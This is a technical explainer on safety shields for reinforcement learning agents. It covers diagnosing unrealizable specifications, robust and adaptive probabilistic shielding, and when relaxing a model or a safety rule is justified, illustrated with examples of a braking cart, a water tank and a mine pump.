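A long specification may contain dozens of requirements unrelated to the problem. An *unrealizable core* is a set of requirements that no controller can meet together, though removing any one of them makes the rest achievable.

*Diagnostic Information for Realizability* (Cimatti, Roveri and colleagues, 2008) proposed algorithms for finding such minimal explanations. One way is to remove the requirements one at a time, putting a requirement back if the specification becomes realizable without it. The tank has rules against overflowing, running dry and switching the valve too soon. If it starts with 98 litres and a newly opened valve, the specification is still unrealizable without the rule against running dry, so that rule stays out. Without the valve rule, the controller could close the valve at once, so the valve rule goes back in. The overflow rule also goes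 back in, because the controller can obey the valve rule alone. The core consists of the overflow rule and the valve rule.

This procedure needs one realizability check per requirement. Könighofer and colleagues instead used *delta debugging*, which tries to discard half of the requirements at once and tries smaller portions only if that fails. On the 16 test specifications that both methods completed, delta debugging cut the total time from 31,470 seconds to 1,660. On another specification, the one-at-a-time method took 4,205 seconds, while delta debugging had not finished after 40,000.

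Removing requirements often made the game against the counterstrategy harder to understand, because it gave the player more moves. The researchers therefore also removed output signals that were irrelevant to the conflict. This cut the arbiter's graph from 715 nodes to 5, and their search found a countertrace for every specification reduced this way. *Spectra* (2019) describes software that highlights the core in the engineer's text editor.

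Repairing one core may not be enough, as Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem point out in *Debugging Unrealizable Specifications with Model-Based Diagnosis*. Their example amounts to a lamp with three rules: it must be on whenever a switch is off, be off whenever the switch is on, and match the switch again and again. If the switch stays off, the first and third rules conflict, and if it stays on, the second and third do. An engineer who knows only about the first conflict might delete the first rule, but the second conflict would still make the specification unrealizable. To resolve both, she has to change either the third rule or both of the others. In *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2021) found more than one core in most of the specifications they examined.

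Könighofer and colleagues therefore compute the smallest changes that resolve every core. In one test, they added a rule that prohibits a data buffer with five senders from storing anything. Each sender produced its own core, and the method correctly singled out the added rule and the signal it governs. Across their tests, searching for single changes that resolve every core left about 40% fewer suspects than computing one core, but took about five times as long. The errors were artificial, and many came from adding one bad rule, so mistakes in real projects may be harder to isolate.

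These cores contain only requirements on the controller, not assumptions about the environment. The controller has to meet its requirements only while the assumptions hold, so replacing any assumption with an impossible one makes the specification trivially realizable. If the method included assumptions, it would present each one as a possible repair.

### The minimal risk as a diagnosis

In a probabilistic model, the minimal risk in the initial state is enough to explain why that state is unsafe, because it is the smallest threshold that any shield could meet from there. For the cart at (7, 4) with 1% brake failures, the minimal risk is 3.94%.

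Recomputing the minimal risk after changing one part of the model helps to locate the cause. For a cart with an initial speed of 4, extra distance has this effect:

| Initial distance | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 3.94% | 2.98% | 2.01% | 1.04% | 0.06% |

The risk drops sharply at 11 because the cart can then avoid a collision despite any single brake failure. At distances up to 10, a failure on the first step makes a collision certain. To meet a 1% threshold from (7, 4), the brakes would have to fail on no more than about 0.25% of attempts. At (5, 4), more reliable brakes would not lower the risk at all.

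The high risk may also come from a lack of data. Suppose tests have established only that the brakes fail between 0.1% and 1% of the time. The minimal risk from (7, 4) is then between 0.4% and 3.9%, and further tests might bring the upper bound below 1%. But if the failure rate is known to be at least 0.5%, the minimal risk is about 2% or more, so further tests cannot make a 1% threshold achievable.

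### From the diagnosis to the cause

If the counterstrategy depends on behaviour that the real environment never shows, the initial state is probably unsafe because of a doubtful assumption in the model. One example is the assumption that the drone's wind can reverse at every step. For the tank, the engineer would have to check whether the outflow can stay at zero for two seconds while the inflow is at its maximum. Software can suggest assumptions that would rule out a counterstrategy, but *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) notes that there can be several to choose from. A solver cannot determine which of them is true.

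If the environment's moves are realistic, a core with two or more requirements, like the tank's, indicates that they conflict, and someone has to decide which one to relax. At (5, 4), the cart's core contains only the rule against touching the barrier, and the environment has no choices. The cart is either two units too close to the barrier or one unit too fast, since (7, 4) and (5, 3) are both winning.

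That is a physical limit, provided the model describes the brakes correctly. If braking actually lowered the speed by 2 per step, the cart would go from (5, 4) to (3, 2) and then stop three units from the barrier. The engineer should measure how much the brakes slow the cart before concluding that it cannot stop in time.

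## When does changing the model help?

Better measurements of the brakes make the model more accurate, and the more accurate model may classify the cart at (5, 4) as safe instead of unsafe. Changing the model only to make the environment look harmless can also produce the same classification, but it doesn't make the actual cart any safer.

### Adding and removing behaviours

"Relaxing the model" can mean either adding or removing environment behaviours. For example, relaxing the assumptions about the wind adds behaviours by allowing stronger gusts, while relaxing a worst-case model removes them by limiting the wind to weaker gusts. Adding behaviours either shrinks the winning region or leaves it unchanged, and removing them either enlarges it or leaves it unchanged.

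To prove this, let Post(s, a) be the set of next states that the model allows after action a in state s. Take a second model with the same states, actions and violating states but fewer outcomes, so that Post′(s, a) ⊆ Post(s, a), with at least one outcome always left. Let W and W′ be the winning regions of the original and second models.

1. From any state s in W, some action a satisfies Post(s, a) ⊆ W.
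2. Since Post′(s, a) ⊆ Post(s, a), the same action keeps the agent in W in the second model.
3. W contains no violating states, so an agent that stays in W is safe. Every state in W therefore belongs to W′.

Hence W ⊆ W′. Going from the second model back to the original adds behaviours, so by the same inclusion it never turns a losing state into a winning one.

A similar argument applies to models that give a range for each transition probability. Narrowing these ranges can only remove possible worst cases for each policy, so it cannot raise the worst-case minimal risk.

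In the cart's original model, every action has exactly one outcome, so no outcome can be removed. Stronger brakes replace an outcome, and the proof doesn't cover replacements, so the engineer has to recompute the winning region. If braking always removes 2 units of speed, the stopping distance at speed 4 is 2 units instead of 6, and (5, 4) is a winning state.

An engineer who doesn't know whether the brakes remove 1 or 2 has to allow for both outcomes in the model. Then (5, 4) is losing, because the brakes may be weak every time. If evidence rules out weak braking, the engineer can remove that behaviour from the model, and the state becomes winning.

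### A finer abstraction

A coarse model can contain behaviours that never occur in the real environment. Suppose the shield's model records the cart's speed exactly but records distance only in blocks of five: 1–5, 6–10, 11–15 and so on. Brakes remove 1 unit of speed, as in the original example. The model doesn't record where in its block the cart is, so the shield has to allow for every position in the block, and it has to do so again after each step.

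A shield that groups distances into blocks of five rejects (12, 4), where the cart is 12 units from the barrier at speed 4, although its stopping distance is 6. At speed 2 in the block 1–5, the cart might be one unit from the barrier, where braking leads to contact, so this state is losing. Braking at speed 3 in the block 6–10 may lead to that state, and braking at speed 4 in the block 11–15 may lead to speed 3 in the block 6–10, so these states are losing too. With these blocks, a cart at speed 4 is safe only from a distance of 16. A shield that uses exact distances accepts (12, 4) but still rejects (5, 4), so refining the blocks cannot help there.

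A refined model must still allow for everything the real environment can do, but it can leave out details that don't affect safety. In the Pacman game that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used for their robust shield, the coins can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways for each position of Pacman and the ghost. Their shield ignores the coins and needs only 4,624 states. Including the coins would make the computation far larger without changing which initial states count as safe.

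### Measurements and probabilities

A worst-case assumption often comes from caution. Measurements can replace it, but no finite number of tests proves that an outcome never happens. If an engineer tests the brakes 100 times and they reduce the speed by 2 each time, weaker braking may still be possible.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a minimum probability for every transition that can happen. Suppose weak braking, if it can happen, has a probability of at least 1%. With a standard 95% confidence interval, the engineer then needs 368 brakings in a row without a weak one to rule it out. The engineer has to base the assumed minimum on knowledge of the brakes, because the tests cannot establish it.

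If weak braking does happen, the engineer can keep it in the model and give it a probability. Suppose braking normally removes 2 units of speed but removes only 1 with probability q, independently at each step. From (5, 4), the outcomes under full braking are:

- The first braking is strong, which takes the cart to (3, 2). It then stops in time however strong the later brakings are.
- The first braking is weak and the second strong, which takes the cart to (2, 3) and then to (1, 1), where any braking stops it.
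- Both brakings are weak, which takes the cart to (2, 3) and then to (0, 2), where it touches the barrier.

Holding or accelerating would increase the risk, so the minimal risk is q², or 0.01 for q = 0.1. The state is still losing, but it meets a 2% threshold.

Squaring the chance of one weak braking gives the risk of two in a row only if the two are independent. If a wet track causes weak braking, one weak braking makes the next more likely. With a 10% chance that the first is weak and a 90% chance that a second follows, the risk is 9% instead of 1%. Tests that always start on a fresh, dry track would miss this, so the engineer also has to record what happens after a weak braking.

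### Learning the probabilities from data

Usually nobody knows q exactly. If the tests establish only that q is at most 0.2, the upper bound on the minimal risk is 0.2² = 0.04, which is too high to guarantee that a 2% threshold can be met. That guarantee requires an upper limit on q below √0.02, or about 0.141.

This can happen without any change in the true value of q. If 10% of tests show weak braking, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about 0.176 after 100 tests, which gives a risk bound of 3.1%. After 400 tests, the upper end is about 0.134 and the bound is 1.8%.

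Robust shielding, the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, applies this to whole models. It has three steps:

1. Sample every action in every state of a simulator, and compute a confidence interval for the probability of each transition.
2. Treat the intervals as a game in which an adversary picks the worst probabilities they allow, and compute the upper bound β on the minimal risk.
3. Build the shield if β in the initial state is no greater than the threshold, and train the agent with it.

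The adversary may choose different probabilities at every step, based on the whole history. The 4% bound for the cart therefore holds even if the brakes get better and worse during a run, as long as the chance of weak braking never exceeds 20%, whatever has happened before. The wet track does not meet this condition.

All the intervals have to be right at once, so each needs more than 95% confidence. In a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions, the simplest way to reach 95% overall is to compute each interval at 99.995%. For the same 40 weak brakings in 400, this raises the upper limit on q from 0.134 to about 0.17, and the cart again misses the 2% threshold.

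If the true probabilities lie within all the intervals, every policy that the shield allows meets the threshold in the real environment. The threshold limits how often runs end in a violation, while the 95% is how confident the engineer can be, from the data, that this limit holds in the real environment.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also limit how much reward the shield can cost. For a known model, the limit is proportional to

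ε = e / (e + p − β₀),

where e is the largest error in β, p is the threshold and β₀ is the value of β in the initial state. If e is 0.01 and the initial state passes with 0.09 to spare, ε is 0.1. If it passes with only 0.01 to spare, ε is 0.5. The shield is safe in both cases, but from a start that barely passes it may rule out much better policies. For learned models the limit has further terms, which account for the uncertainty left by the data.

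The researchers tested the method on two versions of each of three simulated tasks: Pacman, a grid with bombs, and a media player that manages its buffer. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. They gave one version of the robust shield the set of possible transitions in advance and had another learn it from the data. For comparison, they built one shield from the true probabilities and another that treated the observed frequencies as exact.

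In the Pacman game where the robust method had too few samples to produce a shield, the threshold was lenient, allowing a violation in half of all runs. When the method did produce a shield, the agent met the threshold, and its reward rose with the number of samples, approaching the reward it earned with a shield based on the true probabilities. With a shield based on observed frequencies, the agent often earned more when there was little data, but it frequently missed the threshold.

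The safety measurements are less precise than the theorem, since each evaluation used only 15 episodes and each result averages three training runs. A policy with a 5% risk has a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation. An evaluation this small can reveal a shield that is far off, as it did with the observed frequencies, but it can hardly confirm that the risk is within a 5% threshold.

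### When the agent has to collect the data

Robust shielding needs a simulator that can start in any state and try any action, including the dangerous ones. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study an agent that has to learn the transition probabilities while it acts. They assume that the agent already knows which transitions are possible. Every 1,000 episodes, their program re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield.

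Before the first update, the intervals are so wide that every action looks unsafe. Blocking them all would prevent the agent from ever collecting the data that would narrow the intervals, so this shield allows the actions whose estimated safety is within one percentage point of the safest. In most of the five test environments, it rarely needed this fallback after one or two updates. It needed the fallback for longest when an aircraft had to avoid a second plane that moved randomly, because the second plane's behaviour is harder to learn than that of a fixed obstacle.

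Even with the fallback, a cautious shield cannot distinguish an action that has proved risky from one that the agent has hardly tried. In the aircraft environment, the agent settled on a mediocre route early on. As it collected more data there, the route looked safer than the alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it. The researchers therefore had the agent choose at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks, in 5% of steps. The agent learns more this way, but the shield no longer protects it in those steps.

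An *optimistic* shield uses the most favourable probabilities in the intervals instead of the least favourable. It classifies almost every action as safe from the beginning, so the agent can explore freely. For the cart with no data, it would set q close to zero and accept (5, 4). This may be a reasonable way to gather data in a simulator, but accepting (5, 4) is not evidence that the brakes are reliable.

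The trade-off appears in an environment called gravity, where the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in. Without a shield, the final policy violated the specification in 99.2% of runs. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, it did so in 4.5% of runs and earned an average reward of 19.86. With the cautious adaptive shield, it did so in 3.9% of runs but earned an average of only 8.27. Brorholt and colleagues also found that updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 eliminated the violations but made the average reward negative.

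### Repairing a model while the agent runs

The methods so far narrow down the probabilities in a model. A model can also omit a possible outcome, and this may become apparent only after deployment. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that repairs such errors automatically. GR(1) (Generalized Reactivity of rank 1) is a format in which an engineer lists assumptions about the environment and the guarantees that the system should provide as long as those assumptions hold.

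In one example, a controller pumps water out of a mine. It has to pump when the water is high but must not pump when methane is present, because of the risk of an explosion. The initial model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees conflict and the shield has no permitted action.

A monitor compares each step with the assumptions. When one fails, the program pauses the agent and does the following:

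1. It weakens the assumptions until they permit what has just happened. It uses inductive logic programming, a technique that learns logical rules from examples.
2. It checks whether the original guarantees are still realizable.
3. If they aren't, it uses the environment's counterstrategy to find guarantees that are weaker but realizable.
4. It computes a new shield.

For the pump, the program drops the assumption and requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. Weakening an assumption allows more environment behaviours, so it can shrink the winning region but cannot enlarge it. If the guarantees have become impossible to meet, only weakening them can make the specification realizable again.

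The researchers trained agents in a simulated mine where the assumption held and evaluated them in one where it didn't. They counted an episode as successful if the agent obeyed the *repaired* rules throughout.

| Controller | Average reward in evaluation | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent with the original shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
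| Fixed strategy for the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |

The original shield allowed any action when its rules conflicted. A shield that enforces the repaired rules was bound to do well on this measure, so its small loss of reward compared with the original shield is more informative.

In the second test, based on the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. In the model, the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the evaluation this rate doubled once the level reached 48. The submarine ran out of oxygen in every episode with the original shield and never did with the adaptive shield. The repair dropped the requirement to reach divers at some depths but kept the oxygen requirement.

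The timing of the change probably helped. In the paper's simplified description, the maximum depth is 92 and the submarine rises 4 per step, so it can surface within 23 steps. At the doubled rate, surfacing uses up to 46 units of oxygen, just under the 48 it had left when the rate changed. If the rate had doubled with 30 units left, the original shield could already have let the submarine go too deep to return.

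The paper nevertheless concludes that the current state always lies in the new winning region. Its printed algorithm checks only whether the new specification is realizable, which concerns the start of the run. For a counterexample, suppose the cart's model assumes that braking always removes 2 units of speed, and the cart starts at (8, 4). The shield lets it hold its speed and move to (4, 4), where braking that strong would still stop it in time. But the next braking removes only 1 unit, which takes the cart to (1, 3).

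The repaired model allows both braking strengths. The specification is still realizable from (8, 4), because a cart that brakes immediately has enough room even with weak brakes. The program would therefore keep the guarantee unchanged. But from (1, 3), even strong braking leads to contact. The check would have to start from the current state to detect this.

### Can a favourable verdict be trusted?

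An engineer who keeps changing the model until the initial state counts as safe has proved nothing about the real system. Removing enough behaviours can make many unsafe starts look safe, and so can less obvious changes, such as shortening the shield's lookahead. One of Brorholt and colleagues' environments has a safe road and a more rewarding one on which the agent may slip into an unsafe state. With a lookahead of at most 75 steps, their shield let the agent take the dangerous road, and the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of runs, compared with 0% with a lookahead of 100 steps.

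The reason for changing the model should be independent of the verdict. A brake test is good evidence if the engineer would also have accepted a bad result, so she should decide on the number of tests in advance. If she recalculates the upper limit on q after every few brakings and stops as soon as it drops below 0.141, she has many chances to get a low limit by luck. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for this, so her real confidence is below 95%.

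Monitoring can support an assumption that tests have not settled, but how well it works depends on the assumption. A single weak braking refutes "braking always removes 2". "The probability of weak braking is at most 20%" is harder to refute, since three or more weak brakings out of five would still occur about 6% of the time at a 20% rate. No finite run can refute an assumption that something will happen eventually. In the mine, an extended specification assumes that methane will repeatedly clear for two steps in a row, so the monitor can only warn when this hasn't happened for a long time.

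A monitor may also detect the error too late. From (5, 4), the first weak braking reveals the error but takes the cart to (2, 3), where a second would cause contact. From (7, 4), it takes the cart to (4, 3), where the cart can still stop with weak brakes. A brake test before the run therefore helps a cart at (5, 4) more than a monitor does during the run.

What the shield does after an assumption fails depends on how it was built. In the safety game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins as soon as the environment does something that the model rules out. They call the resulting state a *paradise state*, because the agent can no longer lose. Without this rule, the environment could win by doing something physically impossible, such as pouring 50 litres into the water tank in one second, and hardly any state would be winning for the agent. The shield only has to work in environments that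 match the model, and the correctness proof shows only that the specification cannot fail before the model does.

Under this rule, a false assumption can also make an unsafe start count as winning. If the model assumes that braking always removes 2, a shield built this way accepts the cart at (5, 4). If the first braking is weaker than assumed, the game moves to the paradise state, where every action counts as safe. The real cart is then at (2, 3), and the shield would let the agent accelerate into the barrier, even though braking again would probably save it.

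## When does changing the safety specification help?

If no action is safe in the initial state, no shield can exist for the original specification. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* briefly advises lowering the safety requirements in this case, if possible. An engineer can accept a higher risk, look less far ahead, give up some requirements in favour of others, or treat mild violations differently from severe ones.

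Weakening a specification so that it forbids fewer outcomes never turns a winning state into a losing one, because any strategy that satisfies the old specification also satisfies the new one. Unlike removing behaviours from the model, this leaves the guarantee as reliable as before, but it rules out fewer outcomes.

### A higher threshold

The cart with unreliable brakes has a minimal collision risk of 3.94% at (7, 4), so an engineer can admit it by raising the threshold from 1% to 4%. In 1,000 such starts, even the safest policy will cause about 39 collisions on average, compared with the 10 allowed under the old threshold.

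The cart at (5, 4) would need a threshold of 100%, and a shield with that threshold blocks nothing.

### What a threshold guarantees

A threshold of 10% can mean different things, depending on how the shield counts risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a thought experiment. An agent repeatedly chooses between a cautious action A and a riskier action B. The probability of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 10%, and any policy that takes B at most once meets this limit. When the agent reaches the second state, the shield could treat B in three ways:

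- allow B, because the agent can still choose A from then on;
- allow B only if the agent did not take it in the first state;
- never allow B.

The article adopts the first rule and acknowledges its weakness. Suppose that A carries no risk and B leads to a bad state 10% of the time. The shield allows B at every step because each B is within the limit on its own, but a policy that always takes B breaks the specification. Taking B four times in a row has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Never allowing B works in this example, but in other models a rule that strict would block every action even though a safe policy exists.

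The remaining rule requires the shield to track the risk already taken. The violation budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues does this. In the example, the budget starts at 0.1. If the agent takes B, the bad state must receive a budget of 1, which uses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and leaves nothing for the other outcome. The shield then blocks B for the rest of the run, because B needs a budget of at least 0.1.

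The agent can also spread its risk by choosing at random. If it takes B with 50% probability in the first step, it can keep a budget of about 0.053 after either action and take B with about 53% probability in the next step. The total risk is again 10%. In general, the expected budget never rises and every violating state has a budget of 1, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed the initial budget.

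*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* objects that methods of this kind tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they block actions because of earlier risks the agent has already survived. An agent that took B and came to no harm does lose an option it would have kept if it had reached the same state by taking A. But a limit on risk over the whole run requires this, because it also counts the runs in which B led to harm. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that their shield allows every policy that meets the threshold in the worst case, so it is no stricter than the limit requires.

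If the minimal risk is known exactly, both kinds of shield accept the same initial states, but they give different guarantees about what happens afterwards. An engineer who raises a threshold to 4% needs a risk budget for the whole run if she wants to tell her client that at most 4 runs in 100 will end in a collision. With a limit that applies afresh at every step, she can only say that the agent always had a continuation with a risk of at most 4%.

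### Three thresholds for a drone

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also reports an experiment with a simulated drone that must deliver a package without hitting a building. Each grid cell has its own wind direction, and the wind pushes the drone that way with 5% probability. The researchers trained agents without a shield and with shields at thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and applied the threshold afresh at every step.

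Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest and narrowest route, which had a relatively high risk of a crash. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of 0, it took the long way round and earned less reward. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations during training. The agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of 0.

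The drone found a route even with a threshold of 0, so its initial state was apparently already safe. The experiment is evidence that permitting a little risk can improve performance, but it does not test an initial state that is safe only under a weaker specification.

A limit on the risk per step can also allow a high total risk. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield would let the drone make a move that a single gust could turn into a crash, as long as the drone could continue without risk if the gust didn't come. If the drone took a 5% risk like this 20 times in a row, its total risk would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The agent had a reason to avoid such a route because it lost reward for crashing, but the shield would not have blocked it.

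### A shorter horizon

A shield with a horizon of h steps ignores violations after that. Probabilistic models often need such a limit. If every step has an unavoidable risk of 0.1%, the total risk is about 2% over 20 steps and 63% over 1,000, and it approaches 100% in the long run, so without a horizon no initial state would meet a risk threshold below 100%. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests basing the horizon on the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the duration of a safety procedure.

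The engineer can establish all of these facts about the task before she knows whether the initial state passes. Shortening the horizon until the state passes bases the choice on the result rather than on the task. With a horizon of one step, even the cart at (5, 4) passes. That horizon would be justified if the barrier were a gate that opened after one step, because the cart would then have nothing left to hit.

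### Dropping or ranking requirements

If two requirements conflict, the engineer can drop one. Dropping the three-second valve rule would keep the water tank from overflowing when it starts with 98 litres and a newly opened valve. But the rule would then be gone for the whole run, so long after the water has returned to a normal level, the agent may keep switching the valve every second and wear it out.

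*Minimum-violation planning* keeps all the requirements and looks for the run that breaks the least important ones. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, assign a reward rew(φᵢ) to each requirement φᵢ. (LTL, linear temporal logic, is a notation for requirements on whole runs.) The reward of a run τ is

Rew(τ) = Σ rew(φᵢ), summed over all φᵢ that τ satisfies,

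and the planner chooses the run with the highest total. If there are n requirements and the i-th has the reward 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ, each one outweighs all those below it combined, which gives a strict ranking.

For the tank, the engineer might rank "no overflow" first, the valve rule second and "never run dry" third, with rewards of 4, 2 and 1. Suppose the inflow stays at its maximum and the outflow at zero for the next two seconds. Closing the valve breaks only the second requirement and earns 5. Leaving it open breaks only the first and earns 3, so the planner closes it. With equal rewards, the two choices would tie because each satisfies two requirements.

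A planner could try every subset of the n requirements, but that might take 2ⁿ separate searches. Tůmová and colleagues instead combine all the requirements into one weighted automaton and search it once, although the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the specification.

Their method assumes a deterministic model, in which the planner controls the whole run. They also describe an earlier approach that allows for disturbances. It takes a ranked list of requirements and finds the largest m for which some strategy can guarantee the first m, whatever the environment does. This is closer to what a shield needs, but it can drop more requirements than necessary. For the tank, m is 1 because the first two requirements conflict, so the approach also drops the rule against running dry, which is not part of the conflict. Ranking that rule above the valve rule would keep it.

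Counting each requirement as either met or broken has another drawback. Once the controller has closed the valve too early, the valve rule is broken for that run, and the planner gains nothing by following it later. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, therefore measure how much of a run breaks a rule. They divide the run into segments and consider every set I of segments whose removal would leave a run that obeys the rule. If dᵢ is the duration of segment i and ϖ is the weight of the rule, the *level of unsafety* is

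λ = min over I of Σ dᵢ · ϖ, summed over the segments i in I.

If a rule against leaving the right-hand lane has a weight of 1, a car that spends four seconds in the other lane to pass a parked van has a level of 4, and a car that spends ten seconds there has a level of 10. The engineer can also sort the rules into ranked groups. The planner adds up the levels within each group and compares two runs by the most important group first, moving to the next group only if they tie. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues define a *prioritized safety specification* with the same combination of ranked groups and weights.

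Reyes Castro and colleagues rank reaching the destination above all the safety rules, since their planner minimizes the level of unsafety only among runs that get there. This is sensible for a car stuck behind a parked van. An agent in an unsafe initial state usually needs the reverse order, because abandoning the task may be the least harmful option.

### How hard the cart hits the barrier

The cart at (5, 4) has only one requirement, so ranking requirements doesn't help. Contact with the barrier is certain, but the cart's speed on impact depends on the agent's actions. The table shows each possible first action, followed by full braking if the cart has not yet reached the barrier.

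| First action | States that follow | Speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | (2, 3), (0, 2) | 2 |
| Hold | (1, 4), (−2, 3) | 3 |
| Accelerate | (0, 5) | 5 |

"No contact at speed 3 or more" is therefore enforceable from (5, 4). The shield for this rule comes from the same backward computation as before, except that a state at the barrier counts as violating only if the speed there is at least 3. For speeds of 3 and above, the new winning region consists of the states in front of the barrier with

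d > v(v − 1)/2 − 3.

The 3 is the distance the cart covers in its last two moves before stopping, 2 units and then 1. These moves may now end in contact. At speed 4 the cart needs more than 3 units, and at (5, 4) it has 5. The shield allows only braking there and again at (2, 3), after which the cart touches the barrier at speed 2. Since impact energy grows with the square of the speed, this contact has 16% of the energy of one at speed 5.

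Other limits on the contact speed lead to other regions. A cart moving at speed 4 can avoid contact if it has at least 7 units of room. With 6 units, it can keep the contact speed down to 1; with 4 or 5 units, to 2; and with less room, to 3.

A safety specification can also combine severity with a risk threshold. The cart at (5, 4) is certain to make contact, and it has to brake successfully twice in a row to keep its contact speed at 2. If the brakes fail on 1% of attempts, the risk of contact at speed 3 or more is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, which meets a 2% threshold.

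A weaker rule can do harm if it also applies to starts that don't need it. The cart can avoid contact from (8, 4), but under "no contact at speed 3 or more", the shield would let it hold its speed and move to (4, 4), from which it can no longer stop in time. The engineer can prevent this by setting each start's limit to the lowest contact speed that a shield can enforce from there, which for (8, 4) means no contact at all.

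Whether contact at speed 2 is acceptable depends on the bumper, the load and whether anyone could be standing at the barrier, so the engineer cannot determine it from the model. She should find out what speed is harmless before she computes which speed is enforceable, because otherwise she will be tempted to assume that the speed she can enforce is harmless.

### Soft constraints

Control engineers have a way to relax a rule automatically, and only when necessary. In *model predictive control*, a controller plans the next few steps by solving an optimization problem, carries out the first step and then plans again. If no plan from the current state satisfies every constraint, the problem has no solution. Kerrigan states in *Robust constraint satisfaction* that, as with shields, the system can satisfy its constraints forever if and only if the initial state lies in an invariant set.

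A *soft constraint* is one that the controller may break at a price. Let J be the cost of a plan and g ≤ 0 the constraint. The softened problem is

minimize J + ρε, subject to g ≤ ε and ε ≥ 0,

where ε is the size of the violation and ρ is the penalty weight. With several constraints, each has its own ε and ρ. Limits that the hardware imposes, such as the maximum braking force, have to stay hard. If only those limits remain, the problem has a solution from every start.

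The penalty is *exact* if the controller breaks the constraint only when it has no alternative. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000) treat this property in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*. According to *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015), the condition for exactness is that ρ exceeds the largest *Lagrange multiplier*. A constraint's multiplier is the rate at which the cost would fall if the constraint were loosened slightly.

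For example, a trolley's target is 4 metres away, but it must not cross a line 3 metres away. The objective is to minimise (m − 4)², where m is the distance moved in metres, so the multiplier at the line is 2. With ρ = 1, the optimal plan is to move 3.5 metres, which crosses the line although the trolley could have stopped before it. With any ρ above 2, the trolley stops at the line. But if the line is 1 metre away, the multiplier is 6, and a trolley with ρ = 3 would cross the line and move 2.5 metres.

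The weight therefore has to exceed the largest multiplier over all starts from which the constraint can be met. According to *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013), this bound is generally unknown in advance, so engineers tune the weight by hand. A very large weight can make the rest of the cost negligible, and *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that it may do harm. Penalizing the square of the violation doesn't solve the problem either. With a penalty of ρε², the trolley 3 metres from the line moves 3 + 1/(1 + ρ) metres, so it crosses the line slightly however large ρ is.

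A cart controller with an exact penalty on the contact speed would avoid contact from (7, 4) and, with a large enough weight, brake fully from (5, 4). The engineer wouldn't have to choose a separate limit for each start. But the controller would set off from (5, 4) without any sign that something was wrong, so it should raise an alarm whenever its plan contains an ε above zero.

### Does a weaker rule hide the danger?

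One can object that the cart at (5, 4) still hits the barrier, because its brakes and distance are unchanged, and that the new rule only makes the initial state count as winning and stops the shield from reporting a problem. Someone who sees "specification satisfied" on a display may well assume that it means "no contact". An engineer who relaxes the rule for one awkward start may also leave it relaxed for all later ones.

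The original rule, however, gives the cart at (5, 4) no protection, and a shield built for it may let the agent accelerate. Under the weaker rule, the shield has to brake, and in the model the cart cannot make contact at speed 3 or more. This limit on damage is more useful than a guarantee of no damage that doesn't apply to the cart's state. The objection is a good reason to report the result honestly, but not to leave the agent's actions unrestricted.

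Changing the specification helps only if the new rule excludes something harmful that the agent could otherwise do. A threshold of 100% excludes nothing. A horizon of one step stops the cart from accelerating at (5, 4) but lets it hold its speed, which leads to contact at speed 3 or more. The rule "no contact at speed 3 or more" excludes both actions. If contact at speed 2 could injure someone, this weaker rule may be useful for a cart that is already moving, but it does not justify starting a cart at (5, 4).

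### Approving and recording the change

The engineer who computes the shield can work out which weaker rules are enforceable and what each would permit. She shouldn't approve one alone, because she has an interest in finding a rule that passes. Whoever is accountable for the harm, such as the operator's head of safety, should make that decision. If other people bear the risk, they or their representatives should have a say.

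The AI ethics guidelines of an expert group appointed by the European Commission, summarized in *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), support this division of roles. They call for human oversight, traceability, and accountability that includes audits and a clear process for redress. They are too general to determine who should approve a new contact speed, but a specification that changes without anyone's knowledge would be hard to reconcile with them.

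*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions that a shield can also change its own threshold, tightening it when the agent approaches unsafe regions and relaxing it as the agent becomes more proficient. For such a shield, the person responsible should approve the highest value the threshold can reach, and the program should log every change.

A record of the decision should allow an outsider to reconstruct it later. It needs to contain:

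- the old and the new rule, in plain words and in the form that the shield uses;
- the evidence that the old rule is unenforceable, such as the minimal risk or a set of conflicting requirements;
- the outcomes that the new rule permits, how likely they are, and the evidence that they are tolerable;
- the starts to which the new rule applies, and when it expires;
- the name of the person who approved it, and the alternatives that she rejected.

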